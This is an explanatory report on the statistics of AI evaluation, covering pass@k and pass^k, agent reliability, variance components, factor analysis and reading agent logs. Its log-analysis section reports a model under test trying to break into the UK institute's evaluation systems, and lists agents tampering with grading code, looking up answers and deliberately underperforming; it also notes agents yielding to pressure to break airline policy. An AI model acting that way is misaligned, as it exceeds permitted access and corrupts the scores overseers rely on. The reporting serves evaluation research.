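The mean score across runs is the score to expect from a single run. Pass@k is the expected share of questions that the model gets right at least once in $k$ tries, and pass^k is the expected share that it gets right in all $k$ tries.

One model might always solve the same half of the questions and never solve the others, while another might solve each question on half of its attempts.

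| | Mean | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Model B fails all five tries at a question with a probability of $0.5^5$, or about 3%, and succeeds in all five with the same probability. Extra tries don't change A's results. With one run each, both models would score about 50% and look the same. A second run would reveal the difference, because A would get the same result as before on every question, while B's result would change on about half of them.

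An evaluator can't calculate pass^k from the average score alone. Raising 50% to the fifth power gives 3% for both models, which is badly wrong for A. The formula uses a separate probability for each question, so the evaluator has to run each question several times.

A small number of runs can also mislead. Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six runs. Putting 5/6 into the formula gives a pass^4 of 48%. But there are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and only five of them leave out the failure, so a better estimate is 33%. In general, with $c$ correct answers in $n$ runs, the unbiased estimates for a question are

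$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Guessing inflates pass@k. A program that picks at random among four options scores 25% on average but 76% on pass@5, so a high pass@5 on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of ability.

### When variation is noise

A researcher who wants to know which of two training methods gives higher average accuracy can treat variation between runs as noise. Averaging over more runs reduces that noise without losing anything relevant to the comparison.

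For a government worried about break-ins, B is the more dangerous model. If each question were a computer system to attack, criminals with five tries per system would get into 97% of the systems using B and 50% using A. This assumes the criminals can recognise a success and a failed attempt doesn't raise the alarm. Pass@k overstates what a user gets if the user can't recognise the right answer. Somebody who asks B a chemistry question five times may receive the right answer without knowing which one it is.

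The choice is less obvious for a firm that wants to automate its helpline. If each customer asks one question and every failure is equally harmful, A and B do the same total damage, and the mean is enough to compare them. Pass^k matters when one job requires the same thing to go right every time, or when customers with identical cases expect identical treatment. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two.

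The firm may also be able to work around A's failures by finding out in testing which questions it gets wrong and sending those to a person. It can't do this with B, which may fail on any question. A is therefore the better choice unless the firm has a cheap and reliable way to check answers. If it does, it can let B try again after a wrong answer, and B will solve 97% of the questions within five tries.

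Sometimes variation is desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent and not much use.

Whether variation between runs should count can also depend on its cause. Rounding differences on an evaluator's own graphics cards are noise to a firm that will use other hardware. But if a provider's batching changes the answers customers receive, a score meant to reflect their experience should include that variation.

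### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a construct of its own. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and used twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same
- robustness: whether the agent copes with tool failures, changes to its environment and reworded instructions
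- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on the tasks it solves, plus a score that combines the two
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are

The agents ran tasks from two benchmarks, repeating each task for a total of five runs. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the agents ran only the other 26.

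For a task with success rate $\hat{p}$ over the five runs, outcome consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Model A would score 1. Model B would score 0 with unlimited runs but would average 0.2 with five, because a short series of coin tosses usually comes out uneven.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rate better. On GAIA, though, they were no better at giving lower confidence to the tasks they would fail, and users would need that to know when to check.

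Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of the reason may also be that the outcome consistency metric isn't fully independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds in only 10% of its runs can't score below 0.64, because it nearly always fails, while one that succeeds in 50% can score as low as 0. A high score can therefore just mean that the agent fails consistently. Pass^k avoids this problem because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

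How useful the overall reliability score is also depends on what the user cares about. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcomes make up only a third of the consistency part. The rest comes from the agent's actions and its use of resources. An auditor may need an agent to follow the same steps each time, but a passenger who wants to change a flight has little reason to care whether it does.

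The study probably overestimates reliability in one respect. It set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed, but an agent tuned for the highest accuracy may need a higher temperature and therefore vary more.

### Easy questions, sixteen answers

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that uses pass^k as its main measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 questions, some in text and some about images, which most people should find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it gets all four questions right in all four tries, 16 correct answers in total.

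The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the individual scores. GPT-6.2 Astra was first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

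GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores suggest that it is more like Model A than Model B. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would pass only $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on certain questions.

Clustering also affects how errors add up over a long task. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, the model's success rate would fall below half after 17 steps at 96% accuracy and after 35 at 98%. If errors were clustered, the model could complete much longer tasks that avoided the difficult kinds of step, but might almost always fail tasks that included them.

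A model can fail a family even if its answers never change between runs, for example by always solving three of the variants and always failing the fourth. The score combines variation between runs with variation between similar questions, so it helps show whether a model can be trusted with a type of task, but it doesn't measure sampling noise alone. Kelly and colleagues also define pass^4 for single questions, which isolates the variation between runs.

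Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions include an image. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. Averaging over more runs wouldn't remove them if the model misreads a picture the same way each time.

Models would probably fail less often on a random sample of easy, everyday questions than they do on this benchmark. An original question was included only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries.

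They also don't show that people are more reliable. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same questions. People might still do better on the strict measure if their mistakes were mostly careless slips on a few questions, but finding out would require the same people to answer all four variants several times.

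## Dividing score variance among questions, prompts, graders and runs

A benchmark score depends on the questions, the runs, the prompt and the grader. The evaluator chose the prompt and the grader from several that would have served equally well. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, estimates how much each of the four contributes to the error in the score.

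### Which conditions are interchangeable

Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from 1992, explains the method through an imaginary investigator, Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. Smith first decides which essay topics and which raters she would accept. Topics and raters are each a facet, meaning a set of similar measurement conditions. The investigator decides what each facet includes. Smith might accept any college teacher with a doctorate in English as a rater, while another investigator might want high school teachers and have little use for her results. Once Smith has declared two raters interchangeable, any difference between their marks is error.

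Suppose everyone wrote on every acceptable topic and every acceptable rater marked every essay. Each person would have an average mark, and the variance of those averages is the variance component for people, which is what Smith wants to measure. Each topic would also have an average mark, and the variance of those averages shows how much the topics differ in difficulty. Other components describe combinations, so if one person writes well about sport and badly about politics, and another does the reverse, they add to the component for people and topics together.

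Nobody can collect all those essays, so Smith estimates the components from a pilot study. In Brennan's example, people contribute 0.25, topics 0.06, raters 0.02, the combination of people and topics 0.15, the combination of people and raters 0.04, and everything left over 0.12. These figures apply to one essay marked by one rater. If each person writes three essays and two raters mark them all, Smith divides the components that involve topics by three and those that involve raters by two. The error variance is then

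$$\frac{0.06}{3}+\frac{0.02}{2}+\frac{0.15}{3}+\frac{0.04}{2}+\frac{0.12}{3\times 2}=0.12$$

The square root, 0.35, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a person's mark and the average they would get over all acceptable topics and raters. Smith can repeat the calculation for other designs before paying for them. Here, adding topics reduces the error faster than adding raters, and a fourth rater would hardly help.

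### Predicting the error of a larger evaluation

The same arithmetic works for a model's accuracy. A simplified version, which leaves out the combinations, is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{q}{N} + \frac{p}{V} + \frac{g}{M} + \frac{r}{NVMR}$$

for $N$ questions, $V$ prompt wordings, $M$ graders and $R$ runs of each combination. Suppose a pilot study gives $q = 0.16$, $p = 0.0004$, $g = 0.0009$ and $r = 0.05$. The square roots of $p$ and $g$ are easier to interpret: a change of prompt typically moves the whole score by about 2 points and a change of grader by about 3. The other two values would suit a model with 70% accuracy, since a right-or-wrong score then has a total variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, which is $q + r$.

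| Design | Graded answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, one prompt, one grader, one run | 400 | 4.3 points |
| The same with ten runs | 4,000 | 4.1 |
| 4,000 questions, one prompt, one grader, one run | 4,000 | 3.7 |
| 400 questions, four prompts, three graders, one run | 4,800 | 2.8 |

Using ten times as many questions barely reduces the standard error, because adding questions doesn't reduce the error from using one prompt and one grader. With unlimited questions, the standard error would still be 3.6 points.

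An evaluator who ignored prompts and graders would report a standard error of 2.3 points for the first design. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives the same figure, because it uses only the accuracy and the number of questions. The formula understates the error more as the benchmark grows. For 4,000 questions, it gives 0.7 points when the real error is 3.7.

### Judges on one benchmark, questions on another

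Messing's method, total evaluation error, estimates components like these, and the main combinations of them, from pilot studies. In one study, three judge models decided whether 141 responses to 36 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, were unsafe. The responses came from four leading models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score. Their disagreement about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how they reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%.

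On MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, differences in difficulty between questions made up about 80% of the error variance (72.2% within subject categories and 7.7% between them). All the terms involving prompts together made up 2.7%. Romanou and colleagues' figure of about half isn't comparable, because it describes individual questions rather than an average score.

So an evaluator with money to spare should add judges on AILuminate and questions on MMLU. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings on AILuminate, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five wordings eight times each would cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

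The percentages depend on the size of the evaluation as well as on the benchmark. In the invented example, the same grader accounts for 49% of the error variance with 400 questions but 14% with 40. An evaluator can reuse the variance components in a new design, but not the percentages.

Messing also tested whether the resulting 95% confidence intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time, as they should. Three judges, each with five wordings of the instructions, compared pairs of responses from 4,676 matches on Chatbot Arena, and Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Intervals from a single judge and wording did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's opinion. Messing's intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, partly because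 they also allow for judges and wordings outside the 15 combinations, which makes them wider than this test requires.

This is good evidence that ordinary intervals leave out disagreement between judges. It doesn't show that the judges' average is correct, since the truth was defined as that average. Messing's comparison with the human votes is more informative about that. When the judges rated responses from 1 to 5, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with the voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they picked the better response directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

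### Prompts that belong in the average

All these figures depend on which prompts were chosen for the analysis. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Messing excluded it under the rule that all variants must ask for the same answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share of the error due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

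Both percentages are calculated correctly. The 70% is right for someone who considers the fifth prompt interchangeable with the other four, but few people who want to know how much law or biology a model knows would do so. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using the theory with judge models, makes the same point about instructions to graders. A paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument, even if it reads like another version of the same prompt.

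An evaluator could abuse this freedom by dropping every prompt that gives an awkward score, or by filling the list with near copies of one prompt, and then reporting that prompts hardly matter. Kishore recommends fixing the scoring criteria first and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data. Evaluators with other purposes may still choose a different list. A firm whose customers never ask for a letter has good reason to include prompts like Messing's fifth, but it should then use a token limit and a grader that suit answers in sentences.

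Evaluators can also choose whether to generalize beyond the graders they used. Disagreement between judges about a response is error if evaluators want to know how any competent judge model would score it, but part of the measurement if they only want to know how one particular panel would. In Kishore's simulated example, switching from the first aim to the second raises the reliability of the same scores from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is valid, but only for that panel.

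### These questions or questions like them

Questions raise this issue too, and it is central to a NIST report, AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (February 2026). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

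For benchmark accuracy, $q/N$ drops out of the formula because no other questions could have been in the test. With 400 questions and the invented values, ignoring prompts and graders, the standard error is 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.3 for generalized accuracy. For a model that scores 70%, the 95% interval is about 68% to 72% for benchmark accuracy and 66% to 74% for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on new questions.

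Benchmark accuracy is the right target if the questions themselves matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important unsolved problems. Most claims about a capability extend beyond the benchmark's questions, so they need generalized accuracy. Some published intervals don't support such claims. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives agents 89 command-line tasks, reports intervals that reflect only repeated runs of those tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the agent programs running the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

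Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. If its assumptions hold, this method gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

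The method also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report* gives an example from two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with "Formal Fallacies", results on "Penguins in a Table" were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more from question to question. The average scores don't show this difference, but it means an evaluator would gain more from adding questions to "Penguins in a Table" and adding runs to "Formal Fallacies".

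### Two models on the same questions

Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that noise from runs typically exceeds noise from the choice of questions. This seems to contradict Messing's result that repeating each question hardly helped on MMLU.

Messing estimated one model's score, while Wang measured the gap between two models that had answered the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap changes little. Randomness in sampling answers affects each model separately, so it doesn't cancel out when the scores are subtracted.

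Suppose two similar models each have the $q$ and $r$ of the invented example, and their success rates on the 400 questions have a correlation of 0.9. The question variance that remains in the gap is $2 \times 0.16 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.032$, while the run variance doubles to 0.10. Leaving prompts and graders aside again, the standard errors are:

| What the evaluator estimates | One run | Ten runs |
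|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.3 points | 2.0 |
| The gap, with the same questions for both | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| The gap, with different questions for each | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Averaging ten runs nearly halves the error in the score gap between two models that answer the same questions, but it only slightly reduces the error in a single model's score.

The gain can be large. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang calculates that a lead must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the pairing of questions. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with enough runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training. With one answer per task, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging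 over five successive stages of training raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

Wang offers a rule of thumb for evaluators with only one run per question. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Two models near 70% on 400 questions would then need to be about 4.5 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

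The relative size of run noise and question noise depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, though the total was similar. Wang's data also come only from tests with right and wrong answers.

Pairing two models' scores removes the effect of a prompt or grader only if that effect is the same for both models. If a grader is stricter with one model, adding more questions or runs will not reveal it.

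### A bias that passes as signal

A score can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing, because they check reliability, the consistency of a measurement, and not validity, which is whether it reflects the intended ability. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable even though every reading is wrong.

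Unlike the thermometer, a grader that rewards long answers doesn't put responses in the right order. Suppose differences in quality between responses contribute a variance of 0.8, and prompts, graders and runs contribute an error variance of 0.2. Reliability, the share of the variance that would recur under other acceptable conditions, is 80%. Now suppose every grader, under every prompt, also gives a bonus for length, which has a variance of 0.2 and is unrelated to quality. Because the bonus recurs under all conditions, it counts as signal, and reliability rises to $1.0/1.2$, or 83%, even though the share of the variance that reflects quality falls to 67%.

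Kishore built such a bias into simulated data to see which checks would catch it. The data represented 120 learners of English who each wrote to a professor asking for more time on an assignment. Three judge models rated every message for appropriateness from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs per combination. Three simulated human raters also rated the messages.

Repeated runs of the same judge and wording agreed very well, with coefficients between 0.91 and 0.94. Reliability fell to 0.74 when Kishore counted differences between judges and wordings as error, and averaging over all the judges and wordings raised it to 0.93. The averaged ratings correlated at 0.88 with the human average and agreed with individual human raters at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. These results are excellent by the usual standards, even though the length bias was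 present throughout.

Kishore compared the judges' ratings with the human ones and found that the judges' ratings rose by 0.23 points relative to the human ones for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation). Length had a correlation of 0.56 with the judges' ratings and 0.38 with the human ones.

The second correlation is why an evaluator shouldn't simply remove everything associated with length. A polite request often contains an explanation or an apology, which makes it longer, so some of the correlation reflects politeness itself. Kishore's check treats only the extra reward for length as bias, so it depends on the human raters, who might also overrate long messages. It also finds only the biases that somebody thinks to look for, as Kishore did with length.

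### What benchmark scores have in common

Kearns's approach starts from the correlations between scores on different tasks, and doesn't need such a list of suspected sources of variance. It uses Cronbach and Meehl's idea that tests of one ability should correlate more with each other than with tests of something else. If a mathematics benchmark correlates just as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, there is little reason to say that it measures mathematics in particular.

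The data were the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks, all from BIG-Bench Hard. The standard method, factor analysis, assumes that

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a model's list of scores, $f$ is its standing on a few hidden factors, $L$ holds the weight of each factor on each task, and $e$ is error specific to each task. The software estimates the factors from the correlations alone, and the researcher then has to work out what they represent.

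The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Scores on the table problems about penguins correlated at 0.93 with scores on a task about the properties of listed objects, while scores for judging statements about sport correlated at only 0.11 with scores on a puzzle about liars. In the standard analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance and had the largest weight on 15 of the 19 tasks. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and size explained about 47% of the differences. Kearns concluded that the factor was a stand-in for size rather than an ability.

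Kearns then changed two assumptions to create the structured capabilities model. In this version, model size can directly influence the factors, and an S-shaped curve replaces the straight line relating factors to scores, since scores level off near chance and near 100%. The dominant factor disappeared, and three smaller ones explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning that needs a feel for meaning (such as detecting sarcasm), and to keeping track of many steps.

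Kearns argues that including model size showed the dominant factor to be an illusion, but other results in the same thesis suggest that the curve explains the change. A version with the curve and without size gave nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new factors also correlate with size about as strongly as the old one did, so that correlation can't be enough to disqualify a factor. Larger models may be better at most things, in which case a factor that grows with size could be a real general ability.

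Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, lean towards that reading. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They adopted a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They treat the general factor as a capability, and found that it had a much more stable relationship with model size than the raw scores did. The disagreement is hard to settle with leaderboard data because both sides expect the same correlations.

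To see whether prediction favoured one account over another, Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted the strongest models' scores on it. The structured model beat an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks and had a lower average error, but chance could easily produce such a difference ($p = 0.64$). The number of models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the thousands of entries are far from independent.

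Correlations are more useful for checking a specific benchmark's label. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, estimated separate factors for general reasoning and safety and correlated benchmark scores with each. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias classed as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. If Ai2 named the safety factor correctly, a low BBQ score may reflect a model's reasoning more than its safety.

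A shared method can also produce a common factor. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple-choice and scored by option probabilities. A model that handles answer letters badly would lose marks on all 19 tasks, which would look like a lack of some general ability. Psychologists check for this by measuring several abilities, each with several methods. An evaluator could test both mathematics and history by option probabilities and by written answers. If the two mathematics scores correlate strongly and the two option-probability scores don't, ability is the better explanation. If the two option-probability scores correlate more strongly than the two mathematics scores, much of the common signal comes from how the models had to answer.

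## Reading the logs of agent runs

Somebody has to read the log to find out why a particular agent failed a particular task, because correlations between benchmark scores can't explain it. A model that answers one question leaves little to read besides the answer, but an agent may run hundreds of commands before it submits anything, and the harness scores the whole run as a pass or a fail.

### What a pass or a fail leaves out

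Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent fails whether it makes a small syntax error or deletes a whole branch of a project's code. A failure can also come from a bad plan, a missing software package, a refusal or a server that ran out of memory. A pass may reflect good work or an answer the agent found online.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity task that the UK institute had accidentally made impossible. The model under test ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but failed, so the model would have got the same score if it had done nothing.

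A log can also contain signs of progress. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, agents rarely completed a task. Some wrote tests for their own code, and those that did had better intermediate results but not better final scores.

### Mistakes in 152 failed runs

In an early attempt to count the causes of agent failures, METR ran GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, with simple agent software on 77 tasks. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, meaning that general improvements to the agent would probably fix them. It classed another 68 (45%) as real limits of the model and six (4%) as tradeoffs, where a fix might hurt performance on other tasks.

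The most common mistake was bad reasoning, in 43 runs, followed by bad plans in 25. In 18 runs, the agent submitted an answer too early. On one of the easiest tasks, finding a hidden word, the agent wrote a search program and then submitted "fence", apparently at random, after a single attempt.

Fixing a spurious mistake doesn't guarantee that a run will succeed. METR took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until it got one without this mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the ten then succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating much the same action until they ran out of tokens.

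If that rate held for all 78 spurious failures, about 31 would become successes. An evaluator who counted all 78 as successes, which METR's guidelines allow, would then greatly overstate what the agent could do. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably (the 95% interval is about 12% to 74%), and METR chose a mistake that looked easy to fix. Some failed runs would also succeed on a second try without any repair. METR could have measured how much the repair contributed by resampling from the same points without filtering out the mistake.

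The percentages describe one old model and are no guide to how current agents fail.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and compared what they found with reports from evaluation organisations. They grouped the faults by whether they inflate or deflate a score:

| Fault | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up answers | too high | an agent finds a benchmark's answers on the web |
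| Shortcuts | too high | an agent returns a fixed answer instead of computing one |
| Tampering | too high | an agent changes the code that decides whether it passed |
| Deliberate underperformance | too low | a model expects a penalty for doing too well and answers wrongly |
| Obstacles in the environment | too low | a software package that the task needs is missing |
| Grading faults | too low | a scorer rejects correct answers |
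| Refusals | too low | an agent declines a task that it might be able to do |

These are cases that somebody noticed and published, so they don't show how common each fault is, or whether agents' scores are too high or too low on average.

Two of the grading faults affected leading models of 2025. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. A grading fault in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17 percentage points.

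Overly strict limits on numerical answers explain only part of the 17 points that Kirgis and colleagues attribute to them. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the team behind a leaderboard for the benchmark, gives the details. The benchmark's makers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, so where their own results never varied, the scorer penalised tiny rounding differences. The scorer also rejected some valid interpretations of ambiguous instructions. After the team regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and dropped a ninth task, whose dataset had disappeared from the web, the score rose from 78% to 95%.

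Even carefully designed benchmarks can still need log analysis. The CORE-Bench team had checked every paper by hand, but the best agents scored about 20% at the time, and many of the grading faults only showed up once an agent could solve most tasks. In a similar clean-up, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to pass by a shortcut.

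Replacing the agent software changed Opus 4.5's score even more than the regrading did. The model scored 42% with the leaderboard's standard software and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard software than with Claude Code, so no fixed correction would work for both models.

### Faulty tasks in an airline benchmark

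Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline part of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. The agent has to follow a written policy while another model plays the customer. The logs came from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of all runs succeeded, and tasks on which stronger agents failed relatively often. They used these tasks to write a rubric for telling an agent's mistake from a fault in the benchmark. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given the policy and the expected answer, and applied the rubric to logs of failed runs. The models were to attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had complied with the policy, reasonably satisfied the customer, and failed because of a fault in the task. Finally, people checked every task.

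They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Removing the 25 tasks raised the models' average pass^5 (the share of tasks solved in all five tries) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

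Those two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the rise alone is not evidence of faults. Better evidence comes from the specific fault recorded for each task and from a separate review by Amazon, which flagged 20 of the same 25.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the faulty tasks might still be harder than the others after repair. Checking this would require fixing the tasks and running the agents again.

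The rubric also covered only failed runs, so it could not detect undeserved passes. According to the CORE-Bench post, τ-bench has had those too, because it counted empty responses as successes.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. The logs also show that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

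### Crashes and memory limits

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how Anthropic enforced resource limits. Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a memory limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run.

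Anthropic then tried six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reports these results for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Anthropic explains the second row by saying that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, since it saw agents hit the memory limit while pursuing approaches that would not have worked. The p-value alone is weak evidence for this. If the model normally succeeded on 60% of tasks, preventing crashes in 3.7% of the runs would raise the success rate by only about two points, even if those runs succeeded at the normal rate, and noise could hide a gain of that size.

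If Anthropic is right, though, leaving crashed runs out of the average makes the score too high. If 60% of all runs succeed and 5.8% crash, dropping the crashes raises the score to 63.7%. This assumes the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. Rerunning them with more memory avoids that assumption.

Above three times the recommended amount, extra memory not only prevented crashes but also let agents install large packages, run heavy test suites, and solve tasks they couldn't solve before. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a standard set of data science tools. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. The memory limit therefore determines whether the task favors using economical methods or making use of whatever is available. These are different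 abilities, and either can be worth measuring.

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Checking the second condition takes many runs, because in a small test the scores at almost any two limits would not differ significantly.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Infrastructure trouble can also remove tasks from a test. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 problems would be 67% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

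### Timeouts

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish internal validity (whether a score reflects the capability a benchmark claims to measure) from external validity (whether that capability carries over to real use). They note in a footnote that the same token limit can threaten either. If a benchmark claims to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a limit that stops the agent early threatens internal validity, because the score partly reflects the limit. If the benchmark claims only to measure one model with one token limit and one set of agent software, the score is accurate, but the limit threatens external validity because a real attacker might use more tokens.

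This is right, so evaluators can't classify a timeout from the log alone. A firm that will impose the same limit on its own agents should count timeouts as failures, and doing so threatens neither kind of validity. But making a narrower claim about the benchmark doesn't solve the problem for a government worried about attackers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which success on cybersecurity tasks kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million, so a low score under a much smaller token limit is poor evidence that the agent is harmless.

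The log helps predict whether a larger budget would change the result. GPT-4o's repaired runs that looped without progress until the limit would probably have kept looping. If an agent was still testing new ideas when it ran out of tokens, it is worth rerunning with more. Timeouts can also exaggerate differences between models. If many runs end just short of a solution, a model that uses slightly fewer tokens may score much higher.

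### Tool errors

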